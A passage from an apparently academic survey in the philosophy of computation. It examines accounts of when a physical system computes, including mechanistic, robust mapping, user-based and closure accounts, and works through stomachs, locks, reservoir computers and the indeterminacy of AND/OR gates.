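| Mechanism | Yes: keys, circuits and a display | Yes: muscles, glands and a lining | No: its parts are not organised to do anything |
| Teleological function | To calculate | To digest food | None |
| Vehicles | Voltages | Food and digestive fluids | We could choose its temperature |
| Rule | From keys pressed and stored digits to digits displayed | From food to products of digestion | From the heat it receives to its temperature |
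| Medium independence | Yes: only differences in voltage matter | No: it matters which molecules the food contains | We could describe it this way, but it has no function of this kind |

The rock fails on the first two conditions, as do hurricanes and the solar system. Piccinini adds that the solar system takes in no inputs. The positions of its bodies at some starting time do not enter it, stay for a while and leave. A rock that someone uses as a doorstop gains a function, but holding a door does not involve processing anything by a rule.

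The stomach is harder to exclude because it is a mechanism, has a function and turns inputs into outputs. Piccinini tested his account on it in 2007, when the account still required a computer to process strings of digits. The best candidate for a digit in digestion was a bite of food. But bites come in indefinitely many sizes and compositions, and the stomach does not sort them into a fixed set of types. A computer also responds to the order of the digits it receives, whereas chewing and digestive fluids turn a meal into a fairly uniform mass, whatever order we eat it in. Piccinini left the question to the science of digestion and did not claim to have proved that digestion is not computing.

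The 2015 account no longer requires strings of digits, so the argument about bites no longer excludes the stomach. The stomach is now excluded because digestion consists of particular changes to particular families of molecules, such as fats and proteins. The account therefore relies more on medium independence than it did before.

The requirement that a computing system follow a rule excludes few systems. Piccinini uses it to exclude devices that produce truly random digits, since no rule specifies which digit comes next. Shagrir replies that even these devices follow a rule of sorts, because pressing a button always produces a digit. If any mapping from inputs to outputs counts as a rule, almost everything follows one.

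### Maley's dilemma

An impact sprinkler waters a lawn by turning its nozzle in small steps. Maley describes it in the account's own terms. Its input is water at a certain pressure, its internal state is the position of the nozzle, and its output is water at a certain pressure and speed. The sprinkler is a mechanism, has a purpose and follows a rule, so everything depends on whether the rule is medium independent. Maley argues that there are two ways to decide this and that neither is acceptable:

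1. We can begin with the physical system. We find out by experiment which rule it follows, and if the rule responds to some physical properties and ignores the rest, we conclude that it is medium independent.
2. We can begin with an abstract rule, such as "change a 1 to a 0", which by definition mentions nothing physical. Any system that realises the rule is then processing medium-independent vehicles.

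The first method suits brains, because nobody designed them and scientists have to discover how they work. A nerve cell sends signals through spikes, which are brief jumps in voltage that travel along the cell and cause it to release chemicals that affect other cells. Piccinini and Sonya Bahar argued in 2013 that spikes are medium independent because they look much alike whether they result from light, sound or touch, and because a silicon circuit could produce them too.

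Maley replies that neither reason supports the conclusion. The first concerns what causes the spikes, not which of their properties the nervous system responds to. The second shows only that spikes, like corkscrews, can be made in more than one way. He thinks there is a simpler argument. The standard equations for spikes, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, describe how a nerve cell's voltage changes. If the rule depends only on voltage, not on colour or temperature, spikes meet the definition.

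A cylinder lock also meets that standard. The input is the pattern of heights along a key, the internal state is the setting of the pins, and the output is locked or unlocked. The key's material, colour and temperature don't matter as long as the key is rigid enough to lift the pins. The lock has the function of responding to the heights in this way, so on this account it computes. Maley says the sprinkler, bicycle gears, lifts, pistols and torque wrenches would count as computing for the same reason. By Piccinini's own standards, an account that counts these as computing is too liberal.

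The second method avoids these errors because nobody defines a sprinkler by an abstract rule. It also correctly counts calculators as computing, since engineers build them to carry out rules they have already defined. But nobody defines a rule for a brain in advance. If neuroscientists stipulated that a group of nerve cells follows an abstract rule, their stipulation, rather than the account, would determine whether the cells compute.

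The second half of the dilemma is weaker than the first. Scientists can propose an abstract rule as a hypothesis rather than stipulate it, then intervene on the system to see whether it behaves as the rule requires, as researchers do with artificial neural networks. But a locksmith could test a cylinder lock in the same way against the rule "open if and only if the sequence matches", and the lock would pass. This defence therefore counts brains as computing only by counting locks too, and the account still needs a way to distinguish them.

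### Replies to the dilemma

An obvious reply is that locks are for securing doors, not for computing. Maley answers that the account cannot simply appeal to "the function of computing", because it defines computing as processing vehicles by a medium-independent rule, and a lock has the function of doing that. He then considers several ways to tighten the definition:

- Requiring digits would exclude the sprinkler, since water pressure varies continuously, but it would also exclude analog computers.
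- Requiring a system to consult its rule, instead of merely behaving as the rule describes, would exclude hard-wired computers and probably brains. This repeats Fodor and Pylyshyn's error.
- Insisting on a teleological function excludes a pothole that collects rain, but sprinklers and locks have functions.

Piccinini and Bahar had suggested another condition when they denied that the centrifugal governor computes. One of their reasons was that it does not first convert its inputs into signals in "an internal medium solely devoted to computing". Maley points out that the official definition contains no such condition, and he suspects that adding it would come close to requiring representation. The condition would classify many cases well, because eyes and ears convert light and sound into spikes, whereas a lock works directly on the key. But as worded it relies on the term "computing", which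 the account is meant to define.

Defenders have a better answer to the sprinkler than to the lock. A sprinkler is for wetting grass, and a device that applied the same rule to voltages would not wet grass. So the sprinkler's function depends on a particular substance, as the stomach's does. The current wording in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy fits this answer. The 2021 version defined medium independence by what a rule leaves out, as Maley does. The newer version prefers the term "medium-flexible" and emphasises that different media can implement the rule. But a magnetic card and a reader can implement the lock's rule about matching sequences, so the new wording does not exclude the part of the lock that checks the key.

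Defenders could instead accept that a lock computes, but only trivially. In 2007 Piccinini already granted that many things can be described as logic gates, the simplest components of a digital computer, and he didn't mind leaving it vague how many isolated objects count as one. He thought it mattered more that few of them can be connected into something larger. To be connected, gates must produce outputs of the same type as their inputs, and they need power and careful timing. A lock takes in heights and produces a turn of the cylinder, so its output cannot operate a second lock.

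Making this a requirement for computing would exclude locks but not gears, whose input and output are both rotation. Maley's example is the differential, a set of gears that lets a car's left and right wheels turn at different speeds on a bend. Builders of mechanical analog computers used the same device to do arithmetic. It follows the same rule in both machines, so Maley thinks the mechanistic account has to treat them alike. A defender of the account would have to say that one set of gears is for doing arithmetic and the other is for turning wheels.

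Some statements of the mechanistic account are more cautious. *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, a post on The Brains Blog, recommends the account to readers who dislike pancomputationalism, on the grounds that the account implies that only special systems compute, "or at least" that only they compute in the interesting sense. The weaker claim is easier to defend, but anyone applying it needs to know what makes a sense of computing interesting, and whether the gears in a car compute in that sense.

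### Whether function is the missing ingredient

Shagrir agrees that computing is medium independent, but he argues that this condition excludes fewer systems than it seems to. We can describe any physical system, including a stomach, in terms of its degrees of freedom alone. Under that description the stomach follows a medium-independent rule, and the mechanistic account excludes it only because following that rule is not the stomach's function. The account therefore relies almost entirely on teleological function to exclude systems that don't compute. Campbell and Yang go further and doubt that anyone can give an adequate scientific theory of objective functions.

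Shagrir tests the condition on several cases, including a galaxy. He asks why a galaxy could not have the goal of surviving, since it maintains its structure and produces new stars. This objection is weak, because Piccinini ties functions to the goals of organisms, and a galaxy is not an organism.

The stomach is a harder case. Suppose biologists discovered that some abstract feature of its activity, such as the points at which the activity settles into balance, helps to keep the animal healthy. The stomach would then seem to have a medium-independent function as well as digestion. Shagrir doubts that we would conclude that stomachs compute. Piccinini could accept that they do, since he regards the question as empirical, but he would lose one of his clear cases of a system that doesn't compute.

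Immune systems are an actual example. Researchers have studied the abstract organisation of immune networks, which helps the body attack invaders, and some have compared it to the organisation of neural networks. Some researchers say the immune system computes, especially when they see it as processing information, while others describe the same networks without mentioning computation. Shagrir argues that if a medium-independent function were enough for computing, both groups should say the immune system computes. But the disagreement could also mean that immune systems are a borderline case, so it is weaker evidence than a verdict on a stomach would be.

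His last example is the visual system, which almost everyone in the debate accepts as computing. It finds the edges of objects from the pattern of light that falls on the eye. According to an influential theory, it does so by calculating where the second derivative of brightness crosses zero, which is where brightness changes most sharply. On the mechanistic account, the system's function is to perform this calculation. Shagrir asks why its function is not simply to detect edges, since that is what helps an animal avoid obstacles and find food. If that is its function, we cannot describe the function without mentioning what the system's states represent, and the mechanistic account was meant to explain computation without appealing to representation.

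## Stricter conditions for counting a device in

Shagrir's stomach and Maley's lock cast doubt on whether the mechanistic account draws the line in the right place. Another approach is to keep the mapping and add a condition to it. Anderson and Piccinini's condition concerns information, Horsman and colleagues' concerns use, and Dehghani's concerns control. To test a condition of this kind:

1. Take an intruder, such as a rock, and find the part of the condition that excludes it.
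2. Try to get the intruder back in by changing the mapping or adding a cheap part.
3. Apply the condition just as strictly to a real calculator, with its noise and its fading battery.
4. Apply it to an unconventional device whose status is unclear, and see whether it at least tells us what we would need to find out.

### Four criteria and three grades

Anderson and Piccinini's robust mapping account has four criteria, which Kersten summarises as follows:

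- Criterion S, for "state", requires physical states that map onto the inputs, states and outputs of the computation.
- Criterion P, for "process", requires every step of the computation to correspond to a change that the system undergoes by physical law.
- Physical-computational equivalence, or PCE, requires each physical state to carry as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state it maps to.
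- Criterion U, for "usability", requires that an agent could use the system to perform the computation.

In *Descriptive Strength and the Adequacy of Implementation Claims*, Anderson and Piccinini use the criteria to grade computational descriptions of physical systems. The examples in the last column are Kersten's.

| Grade | Criteria met | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | S and P | Descriptions that satisfy traditional mapping accounts |
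| Robust | S, P and PCE | Descriptions that satisfy the mechanistic account |
| Strong | S, P, PCE and U | Descriptions of ordinary electronic computers |

A system computes if it has a robust description. A strong description also needs a plan that agents could use to run the computation on inputs of their choice, and the system itself must do all the computational work, with none left to the equipment that loads the inputs or reads the outputs.

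In a commentary on The Brains Blog, the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski worried that a mechanism too large for anyone to operate would fail the usability criterion. Anderson and Piccinini agree that it would, but on their account computing does not depend on users. They reply that the mechanism could still have a robust description and so would still compute.

### Counting the bits

The equal-information criterion does the most to exclude rocks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a rock that warms from T to T+3 in the morning sun while we label its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1. We can tell from the temperature, but not from the label 0, whether the rock is in the first 0 state or the second, so the labeling fails the criterion.

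We can measure the difference in bits. Suppose we look at the rock at one of the four moments, chosen at random. Before we look, our uncertainty about how far the run has gone is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Learning that the computational state is 0 leaves two possible moments, which removes 1 bit. Learning that the temperature is T leaves only one, which removes both bits.

| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 | Information about the run |
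|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computational state | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Temperature of the rock | T | T+1 | T+2 | T+3 | 2 bits |
| Voltage in a real NOT gate | low | high | low | high | 1 bit |

Each of the rock's temperatures carries one bit too many, so the rock fails. The gate passes because its low voltage is the same at the first and third moments.

Putnam's groupings fail for the same reason. In his run of ABABABA, the physical state s3 identifies the third minute, whereas A occurs in four different minutes. Kersten reports that Anderson and Piccinini give the same answer to an argument modelled on Chalmers's. This is an advance because it excludes the rock with a clock and a dial, which met the causal and counterfactual conditions. The rock's physical states include the number of the tick, and the automaton's states do not.

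A physical state can also carry too little information. If a certain voltage counts as 0 but leads to a 1 only half the time, we can predict less about what comes next from the voltage than from the computational state 0.

The criterion works only when a label recurs. Suppose we map the four temperatures onto an automaton that goes once through four different states, P, Q, R and S. Each label identifies the moment as precisely as the temperature does, so the label and the temperature each carry 2 bits. The process criterion can exclude this mapping for the rock in the sun, because the rock does not warm reliably there, but a rock together with a hotplate that steadily warms it seems to qualify as a device that counts to four.

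This does not revive Putnam's conclusion, since counting to four is just one simple computation. It is a bigger problem for Anderson and Piccinini's claim that their account also rules out limited pancomputationalism. In *Pancomputationalism and the Computational Description of Physical Systems*, Anderson and Piccinini (2017) had already argued that modest versions of that view amount to little more than the observation that physical processes resemble the most primitive computing processes, which seems right about the hotplate.

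Another difficulty is that a real circuit's exact physical state carries more information than the computational state it represents. As a calculator runs, its chip warms up and its battery drains, so its physical state also indicates how long it has been running. *The Robust Mapping Account of Implementation* (2022) restricts the mapping to physical states that are relevant to the computation, which excludes the chip's temperature. But voltage is relevant, and if the voltage representing a 1 drops from 5.00 to 4.99 volts by the next 1, that difference also carries extra information.

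So anyone applying the criterion to real machines has to ignore small differences. The criterion still excludes the rock. A margin that ignores a hundredth of a volt still separates high from low. For the rock, any margin wide enough to treat T and T+2 as the same would also treat T and T+1 as the same, which would erase the difference between 0 and 1.

The account does not exclude every system that people want to exclude. A lock, for example, appears to have a robust description as a simple automaton, because its open position is the same however often someone has opened it. Anderson and Piccinini can accept this because their criteria do not require the lock to have the function of computing.

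### Encoding and decoding

Horsman and colleagues exclude rocks by asking whether anything is using them. Suppose six friends split a £50 restaurant bill with a calculator app. They turn the problem into the division 50/6, encode it by pressing keys, let the circuits run, and decode the display as an amount of money. In the 2014 version of the account, a physical system can act as a computer only if:

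- people have a well-tested theory of how it works,
- there is a way of representing the system that serves both for encoding the input and for decoding the output,
- the system has at least one basic operation that takes input states to output states, and
- the physical route through the four-cornered diagram gives the same answer as the abstract one, within a suitable margin.

Something must also do the encoding and decoding, and Horsman and colleagues call it a computational entity. Without one, the same physical changes may occur, but they are not a computation.

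A stone on the floor therefore does not compute. Like Copeland, Horsman and colleagues reject any calculation that someone fits to an object afterwards, because nobody has then used the object to predict anything. A computer needs a way of encoding and decoding that stays the same each time it is used.

They also mention the suggestion that a photon computes the shortest path through a leaf during photosynthesis. Under their condition, it does not unless someone can identify an entity that encodes a route-finding problem in the leaf and decodes the answer, and the photon's taking an efficient route is not evidence that either happens.

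This verdict is less secure because Horsman and colleagues later claim that an engine is the user of its governor, and they extend that claim to every control system. Such a broad notion of a user means the condition excludes fewer things. A heated room, for example, uses its thermostat, and by the same reasoning the float valve that refills a toilet cistern computes too. Someone could likewise propose that the leaf uses the photon's route, though they would have to show which state of the leaf is the problem and which is the solution.

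Dehghani and Caterina (2023) make the related complaint in *Physical Computing* that the account places no restriction on how people represent a physical system, so it risks the same problems as the simple mapping account. Requiring a fixed representation that works on new inputs answers much of this complaint, since Putnam's mapping for the rock fits only the run from which he built it. But this requirement would not exclude a complicated mapping, prepared in advance, that did most of the calculating itself.

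### What the user costs in objectivity

If the six friends leave before looking at the display, their phone does exactly what it would have done otherwise, but on this account no computation takes place. Horsman and colleagues accept this and compare the case to Egyptian hieroglyphs, which in their view communicated nothing from the time the language was lost until it was deciphered.

They deny that this makes computing subjective. We can watch a student with a calculator and find out whether the student is entering problems and reading off answers. If two onlookers disagree, at most one is right. If a cat walked across a keyboard and typed a program for solving a differential equation, it would not be solving the equation, because cats cannot encode equations. This argument is a good defence of constraint, in Shagrir's sense of limits on what we can truly say, but it gives up observer-independence.

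The requirement of a trusted theory is harder to accept. Slime moulds can find short paths between points, but biologists do not firmly understand how. Horsman and colleagues hold that without confidence that the two routes will agree, users are experimenting on such a system, not computing with it. A slime mould could then begin to compute because somebody published a better theory, although nothing about the mould had changed. The requirement is sensible advice for anyone relying on a device, but it is a strange condition on the device itself. Bacteria have no theories, so the requirement also fits badly with Horsman and colleagues' view that a bacterium can be a computational entity.

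### Devices that choose their own next step

Dehghani's proposal of July 2026 is about what a system needs to compute without help. It distinguishes memory, computation and autonomous computation. A system has memory if its present state preserves information about its past, as a dented car door does. To compute, it must also have groups of physical states that change as the computation's abstract rule requires.

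These groups must remain distinguishable despite noise. If disturbances can shift a voltage by up to half a volt in either direction, the voltages that count as 0 must lie more than one volt from those that count as 1. The system must also reach the right next group with high probability from any state in its current group. A set of miscellaneous states chosen after the event is unlikely to meet these requirements.

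Autonomous computation requires what Dehghani calls closure:

xₙ₊₁ = F_C(yₙ)(xₙ)

Here xₙ is the state of the whole system at step n, and yₙ is the state of a readout, which is part of that system. C assigns an operation to each readout state, and F is the physical change that the operation produces. The readout's state therefore determines what happens to the system next.

Dehghani suggests how to add such a readout to the bouncing droplet, whose experimenters decided when to erase its record. A detector would switch on when the wave energy rose above one threshold and off when it fell below a lower one. Between the thresholds it would keep its state, so that small fluctuations could not flip it back and forth. When on, it would shift the timing of the bounces, and the droplet would begin erasing its own record.

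A rock flying through the air has no such readout and no stable groups of states, so Dehghani denies that it computes its trajectory. Rolling balls can compute if someone arranges them so that their collisions carry out logical operations.

Closure by itself is easy to satisfy. Dehghani acknowledges that a device that only switches between two operations at every step satisfies it, and a household thermostat appears to as well. A calculator certainly computes, but it is not fully autonomous, because the person who presses + or × supplies the operation from outside. Closure therefore helps distinguish machines that run themselves from machines that people operate. Separating computing from everything else depends on the requirement of stable groups, and Dehghani admits that these groups may be hard to find in brains and fluids.

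### A tank of water

A reservoir computer is a good test for all three proposals because it looks like a bucket with equipment attached. Its builders feed inputs into a complicated physical system, called the reservoir, and measure its response. They leave the reservoir as it is and train only a readout, often a weighted sum of the measurements, to produce the right outputs.

Suppose the reservoir is a tank of water. Two motors can each tap the surface, where a tap stands for 1 and no tap stands for 0. A camera measures the height of the water at many points, and the readout should output 1 if exactly one motor tapped.

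It matters which part of the device performs the essential step. Small ripples add up, so the height at any point after two taps is the sum of the heights that each tap would have produced alone. The same is true of any weighted sum of the heights. If that sum passes a positive threshold for each tap alone, it must also pass for both together, and the readout will wrongly output 1. So if the device works, something other than adding ripples is responsible. The taps may be strong enough for the waves to distort one another, in which case the water contributes something essential. Or the camera may respond to the square of the height, in which case the essential step happens in the camera.

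Anderson and Piccinini examine reservoir computing in their book, and their criteria distinguish the water alone from the water combined with the camera and readout. If the only physical state that stands for the output is in the electronics, the water alone cannot satisfy the state criterion for this task, but the three together may. The usability criterion then rules out crediting the water with a step that the camera performs.

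The equal-information criterion raises a subtler problem, because a reservoir keeps traces of old inputs. Builders value these traces, but our task concerns only the latest pair of taps. If the ripples still hold traces of taps from three pairs ago, they carry more information about the run than the computational states do, and the description fails. We could let the water settle between inputs, or describe a larger computation whose states include the earlier taps. An experimenter can test a description against the criterion by measuring how much information the ripples retain about earlier taps.

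On Horsman and colleagues' account, the engineers are the computational entity, the taps encode and the trained readout decodes. While the engineers are still adjusting the readout to fit known answers, they are experimenting. Once they have fixed the readout and it gives right answers for new inputs, they can compute with the tank within the range they have tested. They cannot assume a larger tank would behave the same way, because they have matched outputs to inputs without a full theory of the waves. Requiring a trusted theory is sound advice for a device like this.

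Dehghani counts standard reservoir computers as externally read because the output does not affect what the reservoir does next. Replacing the camera with a float would change this only if the float operated something, such as a paddle that calms the water when the waves get too high. A float that people merely watched would still be externally read.

The groups of ripple patterns must also stay distinguishable until every operation that depends on the difference between them is finished. Suppose the waves shrink by a factor of e, about 2.7, every two seconds, and two patterns start out differing by ten times the smallest difference detectable above the noise. They become indistinguishable after 2 × ln 10, or about 4.6 seconds.

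### Whether the robust account leaves mechanisms idle

The robust mapping account leaves out what a system is for, which has led critics to ask what remains of Piccinini's earlier theory. Miłkowski, who has defended a mechanistic account, finds it perplexing that Anderson and Piccinini do not drop their mechanistic account altogether. The robust account does not require medium independence, and he doubts that medium independence distinguishes computing from other processes. He argues that chemists can explain why hydrogen explodes with oxygen by how energy spreads among the molecules' degrees of freedom. If that explanation describes the system only in terms of degrees of freedom, such descriptions are not unique to computing.

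Anderson and Piccinini reply that the two accounts fit together. They regard the requirement of a distinct physical state for each value of each variable as essentially mechanistic, and they say that mechanistic accounts can adopt the robust criteria. This shows that the robust account is compatible with mechanisms, but not that it needs them. Someone asking only whether a device performs a computation can apply the first three criteria without considering the device's function.

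Danielle Williams, in another commentary on The Brains Blog, objects that Anderson and Piccinini promise a single account of artefacts and brains in their book but give two. They apply the robust account to artefacts. For brains, they return to the mechanistic account and argue that nerve signals are medium independent, because what matters about them is their rate and timing, which other materials could reproduce.

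Williams also thinks that the mechanistic account cannot do what the robust account does. The mechanistic account describes a brain by leaving out details, and however many we leave out, we still have a description of a brain, not a formal object such as an automaton's table. Anderson and Piccinini answer that if what remains after we omit the materials fits the definition of an automaton, we have reached the formal description. They defend having two accounts by saying that the robust one establishes whether a system performs a computation, and the mechanistic one establishes whether performing it is the system's function. A brain region with the function of computing must therefore satisfy both.

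Anderson and Piccinini's answer about formal descriptions is convincing. But it also means that an argument from the rate and timing of neural signals cannot establish that brains compute, because it does not show that the signals meet the equal-information criterion. They accept that finding the physical signature of computation in a brain requires empirical work on neural systems.

This makes Kersten's question about how well the account fits neuroscience more pressing. Shagrir and others have tied their own accounts more closely to how neuroscientists explain things. Miłkowski suspects that computation in neuroscience is linked to representation in a way that reservoir computing is not. In a reply to Curtis-Trudel on The Brains Blog, Anderson and Piccinini say they defined all three grades to show scientists what each kind of description can and cannot do. Neuroscientists can therefore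 still use weak descriptions, but on the robust account a weak description does not show that a brain computes.

To apply the stricter standard, a neuroscientist would have to record many firing patterns, group those that supposedly represent the same computational state, and check whether some patterns in a group contain more information than others about the course of the computation. Nerve cells change with use, so their activity may well carry traces of earlier inputs, as the ripples in the tank do. The neuroscientist would then have to decide whether those traces are part of the computation or irrelevant to it.

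## Testing whether the account settles which computation a device performs

A neuroscientist who groups firing patterns to look for a computation may find that a different grouping gives a different computation. This can also happen with very simple devices. A device may clearly compute while the physical facts about it fit several computations equally well, which philosophers call indeterminacy. Curtis-Trudel (2022), in *The ~In~Determinacy of Computation*, describes why this is a worry. To explain what a system does by its computation, we seem to need a single description of that computation, but a system that fits any computational description seems to fit many. The test goes as follows:

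1. Hold the device fixed and write down its physical output for every combination of physical inputs.
2. Keep the states in the same groups and swap the labels, such as 0 and 1. Check whether the result describes a different computation.
3. Restore the labels and change the groups. Discard any grouping under which the same labelled inputs can lead to different labelled outputs.
4. Apply the account to the descriptions that remain. See whether it selects one, counts several as the same computation, or accepts them all.
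5. If it selects one, find the fact that decides the matter. Then change that fact without touching the device, and see whether the verdict changes.

### A gate with two voltages

An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, discusses a gate that Sprevak used to raise the problem. The gate outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise.

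| Inputs | Output | Reading 5 volts as 1 | Reading 5 volts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V, 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V, 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 V, 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The engineer Ralph Slutz pointed out in the 1950s that the same piece of hardware can be an AND gate if 5 volts represents 1 and an OR gate if 5 volts represents 0.

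Swapping the labels turns any gate into what logicians call its dual. Some gates, such as NOT, are their own duals, so the swap leaves them unchanged. In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf conclude that, except in special cases, a system's physical behaviour does not settle which function it computes. They therefore advise caution about claims that a particular neural system computes a particular function. They also suggest that one neural structure may serve several cognitive functions, each through a different computation.

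The choice is still narrow. A gate with two inputs and one output has sixteen possible truth tables, and Sprevak's gate fits only two of them if each voltage has to stand for the same digit on every wire.

### A device with three voltage ranges

Shagrir describes a device that makes it harder to dismiss the problem as a matter of names. The device distinguishes low (0–3 volts), medium (4–6 volts) and high (7–10 volts) voltages. Its output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and medium otherwise. To describe it with only the digits 0 and 1, we have to group the medium range with either the low or the high range. In the table, the higher voltages stand for 1 under both groupings, and the order of the inputs makes no difference.

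| Inputs | Output | Low and medium are 0, high is 1 | Low is 0, medium and high are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

Grouping low with medium gives AND, and grouping medium with high gives OR. We can't group low with high, because two inputs from that group can give either an output in the group (two low inputs give a low output) or a medium output (a low input and a high input give a medium output).

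A companion device shows that regrouping can do more than relabelling. Its output is high when exactly one input is high, low when both inputs are low, and medium otherwise. If low and medium count as 0 and high counts as 1, the device is an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. If low counts as 0 and medium and high count as 1, it is an OR gate.

Suppose we send the same two inputs to both devices. Under the first grouping in the table, the devices are an AND gate and an XOR gate, which together add two binary digits. XOR gives the last digit of the sum, and AND gives the digit to carry. Under the other grouping, they are two OR gates, which do not add. Swapping labels cannot turn the adder into two OR gates, because it turns AND into OR but XOR into a gate that outputs 1 when its inputs match.

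These groupings are much more orderly than the ones Putnam used for his rock. Each group is an unbroken stretch of voltages, and the device reliably follows every line of both truth tables. It therefore satisfies Chalmers's causal condition and Godfrey-Smith's requirement of resemblance under either grouping. Effective information, one of the measures that Ma and Kanai consider for fixing the grain of a description, can't be used to choose between the groupings either. When the inputs in each description are equally likely, it is 0.81 bits for both AND and OR, and 0.99 bits if all three ranges are kept separate.

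Shagrir claims that for any automaton made of such gates, engineers could build a machine that implements it and also implements a different automaton with the same number of gates. Building one might be expensive and pointless, but it is physically possible. He does not claim that every physical system is like this.

### The argument that content decides

Shagrir uses these devices to defend his semantic account. On this account, a computing system implements some formal structure, such as an automaton, and its states have content, meaning they are about something, as the needle position on a fuel gauge is about the fuel. He adds that the system must mirror relations among the things it represents. The content can be simple, and its source can differ from system to system.

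Fodor held that content distinguishes computers from other things but does not determine which computation a computer performs. Shagrir thinks it does both. His argument that it determines the computation has four premises:

1. A physical system may implement several automata at the same time.
2. When we classify systems by what they compute, we may count one of these automata in one context and a different one in another.
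3. Something must therefore determine which automaton counts in a given context.
4. What determines this is, at least in part, the content of the system's states.

He concludes that the computation a system performs depends partly on content.

The three-range device establishes the first premise. To support the second, Shagrir imagines one person adding with the pair of three-range devices and another adding with a machine that implements only the adder. We would say that the two machines perform the same computation. If someone then used the pair for a task that required two OR gates, we would no longer say so, although nothing inside either machine had changed.

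One objection to the third premise is that we can classify a piece of wood and a piece of metal together because they have the same temperature, without anything further to pick out temperature from their other properties. Shagrir replies that implementing the adder does not settle what a machine is computing, because two machines can both implement it and still be computing different things.

To support the fourth premise, he argues that the device's internal properties cannot determine which automaton counts as its computation, because they are the same in either case, but that content can. If low and medium outputs both represent apples and high ones represent oranges, low and medium count as the same output, and the device computes AND. If we move the device to a setting where medium outputs also represent oranges, it computes OR. All that matters is which outputs have the same content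 and which differ, so the computation would be the same if the outputs represented green and red instead of apples and oranges.

This reasoning settles the grouping but not the labels. If low and medium both represent apples, we still don't know whether an apple is a 0 or a 1, so we don't know whether to call the device an AND gate or an OR gate. Shagrir's *On Egan’s Conception of Computation* gives an example in which content settles the labels too. Two sensors, on the left and right of an arm's grasping surface, feed a gate whose output is high when either input is high. If high voltages represent pressure, a high output means that something is pressing on at least one side, so the gate computes OR. If low voltages represent pressure, a low output means that something is pressing on both sides, so it computes AND.

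The example works because the presence and absence of pressure correspond naturally to true and false. Apples and oranges have no such natural correspondence, so the semantic account also leaves some indeterminacy.

### Looking at the surroundings

Piccinini (2008), in *Computation without Representation*, rejects the fourth premise. He agrees that something outside the device may determine which automaton counts, but he thinks we can find it by looking at what the device does in its surroundings, without asking what its states represent. The surroundings need not extend far, and might include a computer's keyboard and display or a brain's sense organs and muscles.

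Suppose the three-range device controls an arm that moves only when the output is high. Low and medium outputs then have the same effect, so we should group them together, and the device computes AND. This is a good answer for many real machines, since an engineer can establish which outputs to group by observing their effects.

Shagrir replies by changing the example so that the arm stays still when the output is low, moves a little when it is medium and moves a lot when it is high. Whether the device computes AND or OR then depends on whether a little movement counts as moving. Looking to the wider environment, such as whether the arm reaches an apple, may not settle this, because a little movement might be enough to reach small apples. In *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, Fresco, Artiga and Wolf appeal to functions in the wider environment when nearer facts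 don't settle the question. In his book, Shagrir allowed that this approach might succeed, but said that nobody had yet shown that it removes every case of indeterminacy.

His modified arm is not a strong objection. An arm that responds differently to three ranges gives us a reason to say the device computes with three values, in which case neither AND nor OR describes it correctly. The same would follow on the semantic account if the three ranges represented apples, pears and oranges.

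In Shagrir's other example, content and surroundings lead to different answers about what the device computes. Medium and high outputs both represent oranges, but only high outputs move the arm. The device computes OR if we go by content and AND if we go by movement. Shagrir argues, correctly, that we would have to cite OR to explain how the device sorts fruit, but he grants that AND might explain the movement. The example therefore shows that content sometimes decides which automaton matters to an explanation, but Piccinini can still say that surroundings decide in other cases.

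If content and facts about a device's surroundings always picked out the same computation, Shagrir would say that those facts merely explain what content is, so content would still determine the computation. Piccinini could answer that mentioning content would then add nothing.

### Counting AND and OR as one computation

Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo reject the second premise. They think a device's computation is more basic than the logical function we use it for, so we don't need to choose between AND and OR.

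Dewhurst identifies a computation by the physical pattern of inputs and outputs. On this view, Sprevak's gate performs the computation shown in the first two columns of its table, and calling it AND or OR adds an interpretation. We can still distinguish it from its mirror image, a gate that outputs 0 volts only when both inputs are at 0 volts. Either gate could serve as an AND gate by itself, but the two would behave differently in the same machine. The three-range device has three kinds of digit, and a description in 0s and 1s leaves one of them out.

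This removes the indeterminacy but creates a serious problem. No two devices are physically identical, so Dewhurst admits that his view might imply that no two ever perform the same computation. He suggests that experts could decide which physical differences matter, as they do when they compare two people's hearts and blood vessels. His alternative is to accept that even two calculators from the same production line never perform the same computation.

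Coelho Mollo's version avoids this problem. As Shagrir explains it, we identify a computation by its functional profile, which specifies how many groups of physical states the device distinguishes and how it turns them into one another, but not which voltages belong to each group. If we arbitrarily label the groups A and B, Sprevak's gate gives A when both inputs are A, and B otherwise. Coelho Mollo holds that systems made of different materials can perform the same computation, so a gate that ran on water pressure could share this profile. The mirror-image gate also has this profile. We can distinguish it from Sprevak's gate only when both belong to a larger machine in which A stands for the same states throughout.

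On both versions, an adder built from three-range devices performs a different computation from an ordinary adder. Dewhurst says the two machines share an algorithm but differ in their computations. Shagrir thinks this classification is wrong. Suppose a factory makes sensors that all work by computing AND, and someone discovers that a few of them also distinguish a third range of voltages. We would still treat them all as performing the same computation. Experts could tell us to ignore the extra range, but they would then be selecting one of several automata according to what they want to explain, which the second premise allows.

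The same reply applies to two related proposals. One identifies the computation with the most detailed automaton that the device implements, and the other identifies it with the whole set of automata that the device implements. Both avoid an arbitrary choice, but neither explains why the adder is the part of the description that matters when someone uses the device to add.

The functional profile is a good account of what a device can do but a less satisfactory one of what a calculator is computing, because on this view "it adds" describes how we use the calculator.

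### What robust mappings settle

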